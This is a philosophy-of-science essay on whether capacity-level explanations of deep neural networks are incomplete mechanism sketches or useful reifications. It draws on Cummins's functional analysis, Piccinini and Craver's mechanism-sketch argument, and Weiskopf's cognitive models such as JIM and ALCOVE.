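# Whether abstract explanations of deep neural networks are mechanism sketches or reified entities

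## What it means to explain a network by its capacities

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. With enough labelled photographs, it can learn to recognise chairs. Chairs were once a standard example of something computers could not recognise. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. By the time of the deep networks that Buckner set out to explain in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), "chair" was a routine category in image-labelling contests, and networks held the best scores.

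Chairs are hard to recognize because pictures of them have so little in common. Front and back views of a single chair can look quite different, as Buckner points out, and moving a lamp across the room changes nearly every pixel. A common explanation of the network's success is that it abstracts from pose and lighting, which means that it discounts the differences that do not matter and responds to what remains.

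Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation this is. The word "abstracts" may stand in for parts of the network that nobody has described yet, in which case describing them will complete the explanation. Or it may refer to something the network does not contain, in which case it is unclear whether the explanation is a good one. The same doubt arises when people say that a network plans a sentence or represents a bridge. This doubt is older than deep learning, and the arguments on both sides come from the philosophy of psychology, where they were about minds and brains.

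### What a deep network is

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, a constant b and a function f, the output is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This number a is the unit's activation. A common choice of f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

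Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for each label, such as "chair". A deep network is one with many layers. The activations of a layer form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. One set might give a high number wherever a patch contains a vertical edge and a low number elsewhere, so the layer produces a map of the vertical edges.

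A training program sets the weights automatically. It starts from random weights, computes scores for a photograph, compares them with the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a very large number of photographs. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), written when networks were still small, the philosopher Robert Cummins writes that one can train a network to do a task that one has no idea how to do, and still have little idea afterwards how the network does it. An experimenter can read off every weight and every activation, which nobody can do with a living brain, but a person can't follow a description that consists of millions of numbers.

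### What interpretability researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to supply such a description. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says the field aims to find the components whose activations are causally responsible for particular behaviours. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says researchers look for features, circuits and learned algorithms. It also describes the field as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a curve or, in the chair case, a leg. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that carries out one task.

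Early work on image networks matched each feature to a single unit, such as one for red and another for vertical edges. But single units often had no such clear role, and many researchers now identify a feature with a direction in the space of activations, a fixed pattern of proportions across many units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" is used for both the thing inside the network (the unit or direction) and the property of the picture that it corresponds to. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The claim that a network represents chairs specifies a content but not the vehicle that carries it.

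A unit might be highly active whenever a chair is in view but have no effect on the label. To test for an effect, researchers change an internal value, leave the rest of the network alone, and observe the output. They may remove an activation (ablation), replace it with the same unit's activation for another input (patching), or add a direction to a layer's activations to shift the behaviour (steering). Suppose that after researchers removed one direction, the network missed chairs seen from behind but still found chairs seen from the front. That would be evidence that the direction is part of the process that the word "abstracts" refers to.

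### Capacities and functional analysis

A capacity is something a system can do. Cummins treats capacities as complicated dispositions, similar in kind to the solubility of salt, which is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. Specifying a capacity means saying which conditions produce which behaviour. This is easy for addition and very hard for understanding Chinese. Recognising chairs falls between the two, since the input can be any photograph and the right answer depends on what people would call a chair.

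Naming a capacity does not explain it. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and Cummins uses the joke to criticise psychologists who think a general law explains the cases that fall under it. The same criticism applies to saying that a network recognises chairs from any angle because it abstracts from angle, unless we also say what the abstracting consists of.

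One way to explain a capacity further is functional analysis, which Cummins defines as breaking it into less problematic capacities that together amount to the original when the system exercises them in an organised way. By "organised" he means that a program or flow chart could specify how they are exercised. For example, an assembly line can build a car because its stations can each do a small job in the right order. On his account, an analysis becomes more interesting as the smaller capacities get simpler than the original and more different from it in kind, and as the program connecting them gets more sophisticated.

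A less mechanical example comes from Cummins's 1983 book, and Weiskopf retells it in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011). Someone who stares at a bright lamp and then looks at a wall sees an afterimage on it, which seems to shrink as they walk towards the wall. The textbook chapter *Color, Depth, and Size* discusses this as Emmert's law, according to which an afterimage looks smaller on a near screen than on a far one. Cummins analyses the disposition to see this into several others. The viewer can tell whether an object is visually present, determine the size of its retinal image and its distance, and compute its apparent size from those two quantities.

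The afterimage appears to shrink as the viewer walks towards the wall because the distance falls while the patch on the retina, an after-effect in the eye, stays the same size. For a small object, size is roughly the visual angle multiplied by the distance, so an object that keeps the same visual angle while its distance falls from four metres to two must have halved in size. The visual system runs the same computation on the afterimage as on a real object, so the afterimage looks half as big.

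The only role this explanation gives to any part of the eye or brain is holding the afterimage. The abilities belong to the whole viewer, and the analysis, in Cummins's words, "seems to put no constraints at all" on how the viewer divides into components. The later paper gives the example of a person who multiplies 27 by 32 by multiplying 2 by 7, adding 5 and 1, and so on. As far as anyone knows, these are capacities of the person, not of some part of them. On the assembly line, the division into jobs matches the division into components, with one station for each job. Cummins remarks that this is fairly common in artefacts because it makes faults easier to find and repair. A trained network is also an artefact, but no engineer arranged for its components to match its capacities in this way.

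Functional analysis still has constraints. Cummins imagines two machines with the same capacity to multiply, one using the method children learn at school and the other using repeated addition. The second takes about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, but the first does not. An observer can use side effects like this to work out which analysis is true of which machine. Cummins also requires an analysis to end eventually in capacities that the system's structure can explain. Otherwise, there is no reason to think the analysis describes how that particular system works.

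### Mechanisms

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts how interpretability researchers took their idea of a mechanism from the sciences and the philosophy of science, along with an analogy between networks and the brain. Much of this literature starts from the definition Machamer, Darden and Craver give in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce certain changes from a set-up to an end state.

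Their first example is a signal passing between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The molecules and receptors are the mechanism's entities, and diffusing and binding are its activities. Organisation also matters, since the cells must be close enough together for diffusion to work. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities and provide most of the explanation, so the explanation is incomplete wherever nobody can name the activity behind an arrow. Machamer and colleagues drew their definition from molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether it also fits cognitive mechanisms.

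Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, reports Carl Craver's test for whether a part of a system is a component of its mechanism. A part is a component if one can change the behaviour of the whole by manipulating the part, and change the behaviour of the part by manipulating the whole. A unit whose activation is zero for every photograph, and whose removal changes nothing, is part of the chair network but not a component of its chair-recognising mechanism. The test has known problems, which Povich sets aside.

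A mechanistic explanation of the shrinking afterimage would therefore have to identify which parts of the visual system register the size of the retinal image and the distance to the wall, and describe how those parts interact, neither of which Cummins's analysis does.

### Two scales for judging a model

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes two scales on which a model can fall short of explaining something. The first runs from how-possibly models through how-plausibly models to how-actually models. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, with little or no evidence that the system has them. For instance, someone might simulate vision in the programming language LISP without believing that the brain executes LISP's basic operations. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what people know about the parts.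 A how-actually model describes the system's real parts and activities.

Weiskopf argues that the scale from how-possibly to how-actually models measures evidence rather than truth. A researcher who guesses the correct mechanism on the first day has an accurate model, but it remains a how-possibly model until evidence favours it over its rivals. Povich agrees that turning a how-possibly model into a how-actually model means testing it, and need not involve changing it.

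The second scale runs from a mechanism sketch through a mechanism schema to an ideally complete model, and progress along this scale does mean changing the model. A sketch has gaps, which may be marked with a black box or a question mark, or hidden by a filler term. Craver's examples of filler terms include "encode", "process" and "represent", which indicate an activity without specifying it. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they give an illusion of understanding to people who forget that they are provisional. A schema is also abstract, but one can fill it in with known parts and activities. An ideally complete model would include everything relevant to every aspect of the behaviour, and Craver thinks it would be far too unwieldy to enlighten anybody.

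Weiskopf takes this second scale to measure accuracy, and distinguishes two aspects of it, correctness and grain. A model is correct if it contains nothing that the system lacks and leaves out nothing that the system has. Grain is how finely the model divides things up. For example, one can describe the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, as three regions or as many cell types and connections, and the three-region description is coarse without being false.

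The early history of protein synthesis, which Machamer and colleagues recount, shows that an explanation can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that had the energy source and the site of synthesis right, but it was a sketch with a large gap, because it contained no step for putting the amino acids in order. James Watson filled that gap in 1954 by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes, each fitting one kind of amino acid, so that the sequence of holes fixed the sequence of the protein. His proposal was specific and agreed with the evidence at the time, but it was wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, turned out to be very similar across species, so its holes could hardly account for the differences between their proteins.

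As a description of a mechanism, "the network abstracts from pose and lighting" is a sketch, and "abstracts" is its filler term. A researcher might propose that early units respond to edges, later ones to combinations of edges that make up a leg or a seat, and still later ones to a leg wherever it appears in the picture. This proposal is much closer to a schema, but it remains a how-possibly model until experiments on the network support it. Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), hold that functional analyses in general are sketches of this sort, which become full mechanistic explanations once somebody supplies the missing structure.

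### Two uses of "reification"

An explanation may also use a word that matches no part of the system, however much detail is filled in. Positing such a part is called "reification", a term writers use in two ways. Weiskopf uses it to mean positing something like a stable, lasting object where none exists, which he considers a respectable technique for modelling complex systems. The leading example is the symbol in classical computer models of the mind, a discrete item that the system can store, copy, move and delete, although nothing in the brain appears to be that stable.

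Calling something "reified" can also be an accusation that somebody has mistaken a process, a pattern or a handy label for a thing. The critics Weiskopf answers reason this way, whether or not they use the term. The philosopher Andy Clark would give up the word-like symbols and keep a looser notion of representation. Some supporters of dynamical systems theory, which describes cognition through equations for continuous change, would give up representational models altogether.

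Both uses assume that the object is not there, but they differ over whether a model that includes it can still explain anything. Suppose we explain the chair network by saying that it stores a viewpoint-free chair shape and compares every photograph with it, but interventions find no item in the network that persists from one photograph to the next and plays that role. A critic of reification would call the stored shape a mistake and drop it from the explanation, whereas on Weiskopf's view the shape may stay as long as the explanation meets the standards for any explanatory model.

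## The argument that such explanations are unfinished descriptions of a mechanism

When Piccinini and Craver published their paper in 2011, most philosophers of psychology thought that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation were separate kinds of explanation. *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) traces this view to the comparison between minds and computers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that "we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". A computer runs many programs on the same hardware, so one can explain how it plays chess by describing the chess program, without examining the hardware. If the brain is this sort of computer, psychologists can work out its programs and leave the hardware to neuroscientists.

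Piccinini and Craver reject this division. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing the paper, Piccinini describes functional analyses as "just elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they leave something out. They claim that a psychologist who explains a capacity is describing the same mechanism as a neuroscientist, with less of it filled in. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, points out that Piccinini and Craver still leave psychologists free to choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to run and which concepts to use.

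### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. So psychologists' explanations of capacities are mechanistic explanations, though incomplete ones.

Most philosophers on both sides accept that psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis, and premise 3 follows from the definition of a sketch, so the argument depends on premise 2. That premise seems false at first. A mechanistic explanation describes both what the components do and their structure, such as their shape, location and connections, while a functional analysis describes only what gets done and often mentions no components.

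### Three kinds of functional analysis

Piccinini and Craver distinguish three kinds of functional analysis and argue for each that it tacitly describes components.

A task analysis breaks a capacity of a whole system into simpler capacities of the same system. Bantegnie (2022), in *Psychology and Neuroscience*, gives the example of following a recipe, which requires the ability to read, the ability to recognise the ingredients, and so on. This list names no brain regions. Piccinini and Craver argue that such a list explains nothing unless components of the system exhibit the listed capacities, because a capacity can be divided in endless ways. For example, the chair network's capacity could be divided into recognising wooden chairs and recognising all other chairs, which together make up the original capacity but don't explain how the network recognises chairs. Piccinini and Craver call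 this an arbitrary partition. They hold that a sub-capacity is a genuine part of the larger one only if specific components or configurations of components exhibit it.

Some non-arbitrary divisions describe a different system from the one in question. Repeated addition, for example, is a valid way to multiply. Either of Cummins's two multiplying machines could have been built to use it, but only one does, because only that one has components that add the same number repeatedly. Piccinini and Craver argue that a task analysis cut off from components has no connection to the causal structure the machine actually has, as opposed to one it might have had. They conclude that a task analysis is either an elliptical mechanistic explanation or "no explanation at all".

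This does not require each sub-capacity to have its own place in the system. Barberis notes that Piccinini and Craver allow for components so spread across the brain that the usual methods of localization fail. This matters for Cummins's example of a person multiplying 27 by 32, because each smaller step may involve much of the brain.

An analysis by internal states explains a system's behaviour by the states it is in. In Bantegnie's example, someone waves at Yosra because she wants to greet her and believes that Yosra will see the wave. A simpler case is a machine that sells drinks for two coins. After the first coin, it enters a state in which one more coin will produce a drink. This description mentions no components, but something in the machine, perhaps a lever or a memory cell, has to change when the first coin goes in and stay changed until the second arrives. Piccinini and Craver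 hold that the internal states in a functional analysis must be states of components. They argue that if an analyst refuses to say anything about how components behave, we can no longer tell an explanation from a model that merely predicts the right behaviour.

The remaining kind is the box-and-arrow model, or "boxology". Each box stands for a component identified by its job, and the arrows show how information flows between components. A model of face recognition might have a box that stores the faces a person has seen before. Such a model already refers to components explicitly and omits only their structure. A neuroscientist could supply some of that structure by finding that part of the fusiform face area, a brain region involved in recognising faces, stores these faces. Since many different diagrams can fit the same behaviour, Piccinini and Craver think psychologists will produce better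 descriptions if they also require the boxes to match real components.

Bantegnie thinks the thesis is plausible only for boxologies. The drinks machine keeps its capacity to sell drinks while idle, so a passing state cannot explain why it has that capacity, although it can explain what the machine did on one occasion. A task analysis ascribes the smaller capacities to the whole system, whereas a mechanistic explanation ascribes them to its parts. Bantegnie calls this position a mild departure from Piccinini and Craver, because boxologies can explain every capacity that task analyses can.

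The restriction matters more for networks. The explanation that the chair network "abstracts from pose and lighting" ascribes an ability to the whole network, so it is closer to a task analysis. On Bantegnie's version, it would become a mechanism sketch only when somebody proposed that certain components do the abstracting.

### How function and structure constrain each other

Against Cummins, Piccinini and Craver think that a functional analysis and the system's division into components constrain each other directly.

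Facts about structure can rule out a functional analysis, much as they ruled out Watson's proposal about protein synthesis. Suppose someone explains the chair network by saying that it compares each photograph with the previous one. If the network keeps no information from one photograph to the next, it has no component that could make the comparison, and the explanation is wrong even if it predicts every label.

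Researchers can, in turn, use a functional analysis to decide what to look for. Cummins's analysis of the shrinking afterimage includes a capacity to determine distance, so a researcher can look for cells whose activity changes with distance. Without some idea of what the cells do, a complete list of their firing rates would explain very little. Boone and Piccinini conclude that neither structure nor function comes first when cognitive neuroscientists decide what kinds of things the brain contains.

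Critics of the thesis accept that every activity needs something to perform it. But they deny that describing the activity requires describing the performer, as Rumana (2025) explains in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. Different structures can carry out the same function (multiple realisation), so a generalisation about the function may hold across all of them.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave one answer, using the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and are both tough. Kim argued that because they are different kinds of thing with different causal powers, finding that a generalisation holds for samples of jadeite gives no good reason to expect it to hold for nephrite. Rumana prefers to concede that some functional generalisations hold across different structures, and to defend the thesis only for explanations of individual events.

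### Is the thesis trivial or too demanding?

Critics can also raise a dilemma about how much a sketch must contain. Anyone who gives a functional analysis assumes that some part of the system performs the function. If this assumption is enough to make the analysis mechanistic, everybody is already a mechanist and the thesis is trivial. If Piccinini and Craver require more, such as knowing what the parts are and how they interact, the thesis seems too demanding, because psychologists appear to have explained a good deal without that knowledge.

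One example is an experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, which Lawrence Shapiro has used against the thesis and Rumana discusses at length. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the test number had been on the list and another if not. Someone who searches their memory of a six-number list and stops at a match will make three and a half comparisons on average when the number is there, and six when it isn't. So they should respond faster when it is there. Sternberg found no such difference, and concluded that people check the whole list even after finding a match. His conclusion seems to explain the response times without specifying where in the brain the checking happens.

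A reader who commented on Piccinini's blog post gave a similar example. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon analysed how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and the reader said their predictions were around 90% accurate. The reader argued that it would be a striking accident for an analysis to do so well without explaining anything, but granted that the analysis explains only the stages of the task, their order and the result.

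In response to this sort of success, Piccinini and Craver argue that two theories can describe different internal mechanisms and still predict exactly the same behaviour. A machine could, for example, multiply by the school method, but calculate how long repeated addition would have taken and wait that long before answering. An observer who relied on timing would wrongly conclude that the machine used repeated addition. The example shows that the correct analysis depends on what happens inside the machine, and that looking inside could settle a question that behaviour leaves open. It doesn't show that behavioural evidence is worthless, because a clever experiment might disable the delay, and an observer might reasonably prefer the simpler hypothesis that there is no delay.

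This suggests a way out of the dilemma. A sketch need not identify its components, but it must imply something about them that could turn out to be false. Sternberg's explanation does this, since it would be wrong if the process in the brain stopped when it found a match. Putnam's remark about Swiss cheese is hard to reconcile with this requirement, so the thesis is not trivial. But calling an explanation a sketch then becomes a much milder criticism, because a sketch can still answer the question somebody asked.

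Rumana goes further and concedes that the thesis fails for Sternberg's explanation. Sternberg was answering a contrastive question: why people took no longer when the test number was absent. Contrastive questions have narrow answers. The poison is enough to explain why Socrates died rather than lived, whereas a non-contrastive explanation of his death would include everything that made a difference to any aspect of the event. Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right about non-contrastive explanations of a single event. These have to include the objects as well as the activities, because both made a difference.

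The restricted argument is less open to objection but covers fewer explanations. It would apply to a full account of why the network labelled one particular photograph "chair". But people who say that the network abstracts from pose usually want to explain why it recognises chairs in general, or why it succeeds where older programs failed, and Rumana's defence does not cover those explanations.

### How much detail a complete explanation needs

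If functional analyses are incomplete because they leave things out, it may seem that a complete explanation would leave out nothing. Barberis thinks this gets scientific modelling wrong, because models that leave out detail can apply to more systems. The argument, which comes from the philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg, is about sets. Let M₁ be the set of models that fit a description d. If a description d′ is more precise than d, then the models that fit d′ form a smaller set M₂ within M₁:

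M₂ ⊂ M₁

So d′ applies to fewer possible systems than d does. A modeller can't increase both precision and this kind of generality at once.

Barberis turns this into a dilemma for Piccinini and Craver. If mechanists value generality, they should accept that a psychologist can reasonably give up structural detail for more generality, and that the result may be a satisfactory explanation. If they do not value generality, then psychologists and mechanists have different aims, and it is hard to see why functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation. Piccinini and Craver are open to this objection because they write in their 2011 paper that explanations with the mechanistic details are deeper than those without them.

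Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, reply that mechanists never needed to demand maximal detail. Even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation usually involves abstraction, because explaining a general phenomenon requires picking out the components, causal powers and relations that produce it and omitting the rest. An explanation is a sketch when it lacks something relevant to the phenomenon, and leaving out detail that makes no difference to the phenomenon does not make it one.

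Suppose, for example, that rounding every weight in the chair network to three decimal places changed none of its labels. An explanation of those labels could then leave out the remaining digits without being any worse. But if the explanation mentions something that responds to chair legs, and nobody knows which units do this or how, the explanation has a gap.

Craver had already accepted something similar for the hippocampus. Barberis reports that Craver compared detailed drawings of individual neurons, textbook diagrams of the main circuit, and computational models that keep only the functions of a few regions. A surgeon needs the precise version, but the abstract models show regularities that the precise ones obscure. Craver thinks each contributes in its own way to explaining what the hippocampus does.

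This reply answers Barberis's objection, but it also makes it harder to say which functional analyses are sketches, because how much structure is relevant depends on what we want to explain. The details of a network's circuits may matter a great deal if we want to explain why it misses chairs photographed from below, but most of them are irrelevant to why many networks with different circuits all learn to recognise chairs. An explanation of that shared ability might therefore be complete even if it describes very little structure. For Boone and Piccinini it would still be mechanistic, because it would pick out components and their organisation, however abstractly.

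### Whether tasks lie outside the mechanism

Rumana defends a restricted form of the thesis against the usual objections but also raises a new one. Psychologists often want to explain why people get the right answer, and what makes an answer right may not be part of any mechanism in the person.

In Sternberg's experiment, whether a response is correct depends on a series of facts about the marks on the paper and the instructions. Sternberg's account of the participant has a matching series of steps:

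| What makes a response correct | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Ink marks form digits | Encodes the marks |
| The digits stand for numbers | Represents the numbers |
| The test number is or isn't on the list | Identifies whether it is on the list |
| One lever therefore expresses a true answer | Reaches a verdict |
| Pulling that lever is correct | Pulls a lever |

The facts on the left do not cause one another the way events in a brain do. On Rumana's view, a functional analysis explains how participants manage to be correct by showing that the two series correspond. Part of what the analysis describes is therefore outside the mechanism, so finding more components would not make the analysis a purely mechanistic explanation.

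Rumana describes the matching in mathematical terms. A mapping f from one structure to another is a homomorphism if it preserves the operations that combine their elements:

f(x • y) = f(x) ∗ f(y)

This condition is weak here because any two chains of five steps would satisfy it. Rumana therefore adds that each step in the participant must "register" the corresponding fact about the task, in the way that representing a number registers what the digit stands for. The participant's mechanism can also have finer details that correspond to nothing in the task. For example, the participant searches the whole list, which the task doesn't require because a search that stopped at a match would also give correct answers.

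Rumana argues only that functional analysis is distinct if tasks are independent of mechanisms. A mechanist can deny that they are, and say that a task is simply what a mechanism does or what natural selection shaped it to do. Rumana replies that neither of these is the same as being correct, since a mechanism might reliably produce a wrong answer. A mechanist can also object that "register" is another filler term, like "encode" and "represent". Rumana admits that psychologists usually leave such terms unexplained, but suggests that a component registers a fact about the task when it satisfies a constraint that the fact places on the whole mechanism.

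Chair recognition fits the argument rather well. A complete account of the weights and activations would explain why the network gives the label "chair", but explaining why the label is correct would require a fact about how people use the word. Still, this makes abstract explanations less independent of mechanism than they were on the older view. In a related paper on how barn owls locate sounds, Rumana argues that a complete explanation of success at a task needs both the mechanism and its fit with the task, so an analysis that left out the mechanism would still be unfinished.

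### What analyses are and what they should be

Piccinini and Craver argue that a functional analysis without a mechanism behind it would fail to explain. Bantegnie's main objection is that this shows at most that psychologists ought to be describing mechanisms, not that they are. The objection matters because whether functional analyses are mechanism sketches depends on what psychologists are doing when they explain a capacity.

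The objection relies on Bantegnie's account of a sketch as an explanation whose author intends its functional terms to refer to neural structures. Bantegnie thinks a sketch can't be a mix of neural terms and gaps, because psychologists' analyses often contain no neural terms. On Bantegnie's account, Premise 2 becomes the radical claim that there are no functional analyses in the traditional sense, because psychologists always intend their functional terms to refer to neural structures.

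One might defend Piccinini and Craver by reading their argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, functional analyses succeed in explaining capacities, and the best explanation of their success is that they describe mechanisms. Bantegnie replies that the premise that all functional analyses succeed is plainly false, while the premise that some succeed supports a conclusion about only some analyses.

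Bantegnie would rather look at the history of psychology. If psychologists replaced their functional terms with neural ones as neuroscience advanced, this would be evidence that they had meant to refer to neural structures. The philosopher Catherine Stinson has described cases from research on attention and memory in which this did not happen. Bantegnie does not count these as a refutation, since a person may intend to refer to a structure without ever learning its name.

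Piccinini and Craver could avoid much of this by rejecting the definition in terms of intentions. Rumana, for instance, classifies explanations by what they represent. A street map with streets missing is incomplete whether or not the mapmaker knew about them. Bantegnie's objection is strongest against claims about psychology as a practice, and weaker against the claim that an analysis needs components to be true of a system.

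Bantegnie also distinguishes what an author intends a term to refer to from what it does refer to. On the standard account, from the philosopher David Lewis, a functional term refers to whatever structure performs the function the theory specifies. If no structure performs it, the term refers to nothing. Someone who says that the chair network stores a viewpoint-free chair shape may intend to refer to a component even if no such component exists. In that case, adding detail could not complete the explanation as it stands. Weiskopf argues that such an explanation can still be good, although Povich disputes his examples.

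## The argument that useful models name things the mechanism does not contain

Weiskopf grants that some psychological models are unfinished descriptions of mechanisms. In his 2011 paper, he makes the disputed claim that other models explain well even though they contain things that match no part of the brain, so adding detail would never turn them into descriptions of a mechanism. He argues from three computer models of how people recognise and classify objects.

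He calls them cognitive models. They explain a capacity by describing representations, the processes that transform them, and the limited resources, such as attention, that those processes use. Unlike Cummins's analysis of the shrinking afterimage, these models have components, and the arrows between the components stand for causes, so on paper they look just like models of mechanisms.

### Recognising objects from simple solids

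In 1992, John Hummel and Irving Biederman published JIM ("John and Irv's Model"), a small neural network that builds on Biederman's idea that people recognise an object by breaking it into simple solids called geons, such as bricks, cylinders and cones. A chair might be a flat brick for the seat, another for the back, and four thin cylinders for the legs. Since geons are three-dimensional, the same description fits the chair from many angles.

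JIM has seven layers:

| Layer | What its units represent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Edges in a line drawing of the object |
| 2 | Corners where edges meet, axes of symmetry, and filled regions ("blobs") |
| 3 | Attributes of the geons, such as size, orientation and whether the cross-section is straight or curved |
| 4 and 5 | Relations between geons, such as one being above another |
| 6 | A single geon together with its relations to the others |
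| 7 | The object |

In the third layer, a drawing of an upright cylinder on top of a horizontal brick activates the units for "vertical", "horizontal", "curved" and "straight" together, and their activations do not show which orientation belongs to which shape. JIM solves this problem by having units that respond to the same geon fire in step with one another and out of step with the units for other geons. Matching attributes in this way is called binding.

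Like people, JIM recognises an object almost as well when its picture changes size, moves, or flips into its mirror image, but does worse when the picture is rotated in its own plane. Hummel and Biederman had no method for finding axes of symmetry, so they entered those values into JIM by hand. Weiskopf treats this as a black box that later work should fill, so he agrees that JIM is incomplete in at least one place.

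### Sorting things into categories

ALCOVE, which John Kruschke published in 1992, classifies a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. It represents each item by its values on several dimensions, such as size and colour. An "attentional gate" on each dimension sets how much that dimension counts. In a simple version, the distance between a new item x and a remembered example y is

d = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

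where a₁, a₂ and so on are the settings of the gates. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s = e^(−d)

Suppose an animal differs from a remembered cat by 2 units in colour and 1 unit in shape. If both gates are 1, the distance is 3 and the similarity is about 0.05. If the colour gate is 0, the distance falls to 1 and the similarity rises to about 0.37, so the animal is much more likely to count as a cat.

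SUSTAIN, a 2004 model by Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis, also has attentional gates, but it usually stores clusters instead of separate examples. A cluster summarises many similar items, though an unusual item can have its own cluster if that reduces errors. The clusters compete, and the winner fills in whatever the input left out, such as the animal's name.

### Three techniques

Weiskopf identifies three techniques by which modellers put things into a model that match no part of the system: reification, functional abstraction and fictionalization.

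Weiskopf treats symbols as reified because anything in the brain that might serve as a symbol is itself a process, so there is no clear line between a representation and the process that operates on it. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of sentence comprehension also reifies something. It includes a limited supply of "activation", which here means a resource shared by the whole system, not the output of a unit. When the supply falls, the system can process less. No single thing in the brain corresponds to this supply. Just and colleagues say that it stands for the working of neurotransmitters, the metabolic systems that support brain tissue, and the tissue's connections and general condition. Treating all this as one quantity makes it easier to explain why people differ in how well they understand sentences and why brain injuries impair understanding.

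Functional abstraction divides a system by the functions it performs. Weiskopf thinks JIM's layers are unlikely to match the brain's visual areas, even though those areas also form a rough hierarchy. The brain probably takes several steps between detecting edges and detecting corners, and it may not have separate maps for corners, axes and blobs. Attentional gates are a clearer case, because a gate marks a place in the model where attention affects classification, but attention could have that effect without acting at any one place in the brain.

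Researchers have suggested brain locations for some components of these models. Love and Gureckis proposed that the hippocampus creates SUSTAIN's new clusters, that the perirhinal cortex detects whether an item is familiar, and that the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. Weiskopf replies that each of these regions has many other functions. The proposal also gives no location for the store itself, which he thinks is probably spread over much of the cortex.

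Fictionalization goes further, because the modeller knows that the component is not there. JIM uses "fast enabling links" to synchronise the right units. These links are separate from the connections that raise and lower activation, and signals cross them at infinite speed. Hummel and Biederman call this assumption "clearly incorrect", though they add that the task does not require infinite speed. They did not treat the links as a stopgap, however, and argued that they were better than the other ways they had considered to produce synchrony. Since distant regions of the brain do seem to synchronise their activity, Weiskopf concludes that something in the brain other than a fast enabling link performs this function.

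### Whether these models explain anything

A model can fit the data without explaining it. Craver's example is the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, which describes how the flow of ions through a nerve cell's membrane varies with voltage but not what makes the channels open and close. An obvious objection to Weiskopf is that a model with no counterpart in the brain can only describe the data in this way and cannot explain it.

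He answers that researchers can use explanatory models, unlike descriptions, to work out what would happen if things were different and how to change the result. They can run ALCOVE with new items, reset its gates, or disable some of its units to imitate brain damage, and compare the results with what people do. He thinks the models can be used this way because they capture part of the brain's causal structure, even though they divide it differently than a neuroscientist's model does.

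Weiskopf also argues that attentional gates pass Craver's test for real parts of a mechanism. According to Craver, a real part has a stable set of properties, is detectable by several independent methods, is open to intervention, and exists under normal conditions. Attentional gates always work by stretching or compressing the dimensions on which people compare things. Their effects show up in how people classify items, how similar they judge them to be, and what mistakes they make about features they were ignoring. Experimenters can shift attention with rewards and disrupt it with distractions, and attention has a role in normal thought.

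Mechanists could treat this as a concession. Piccinini and Craver allow a component to be any robustly detectable configuration of structural properties, however widely it is spread through the brain. If gates pass Craver's test, they may be components, and ALCOVE may describe a mechanism. Weiskopf concludes instead that the test is not specific to mechanisms. Cummins could apply the same four criteria to a person's capacities, even though capacities are not parts of anything.

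The evidence fits Weiskopf's reading of the test better, but it doesn't establish that gates are real. It shows that people can give more weight to colour than to shape. That is a capacity, and by Weiskopf's own account a gate is an item in the model that stands in for it. The results could be the same whether the brain had something like a separate gate for each dimension or adjusted the comparison in some other way. So mechanists cannot use them to show that gates are components, and Weiskopf can show at most that attention exists. Fast enabling links do worse on the test because nobody could detect or manipulate a connection of infinite speed, though the synchrony they produce could pass.

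### Charges that the models are immature or arbitrary

Weiskopf accepts that some cognitive models may turn out to be sketches, if researchers locate each component in the brain. He denies that this has to happen. Researchers could improve ALCOVE by specifying more exactly how attention changes similarity, but the new details would also be functional abstractions, and the model would be no closer to describing neurons.

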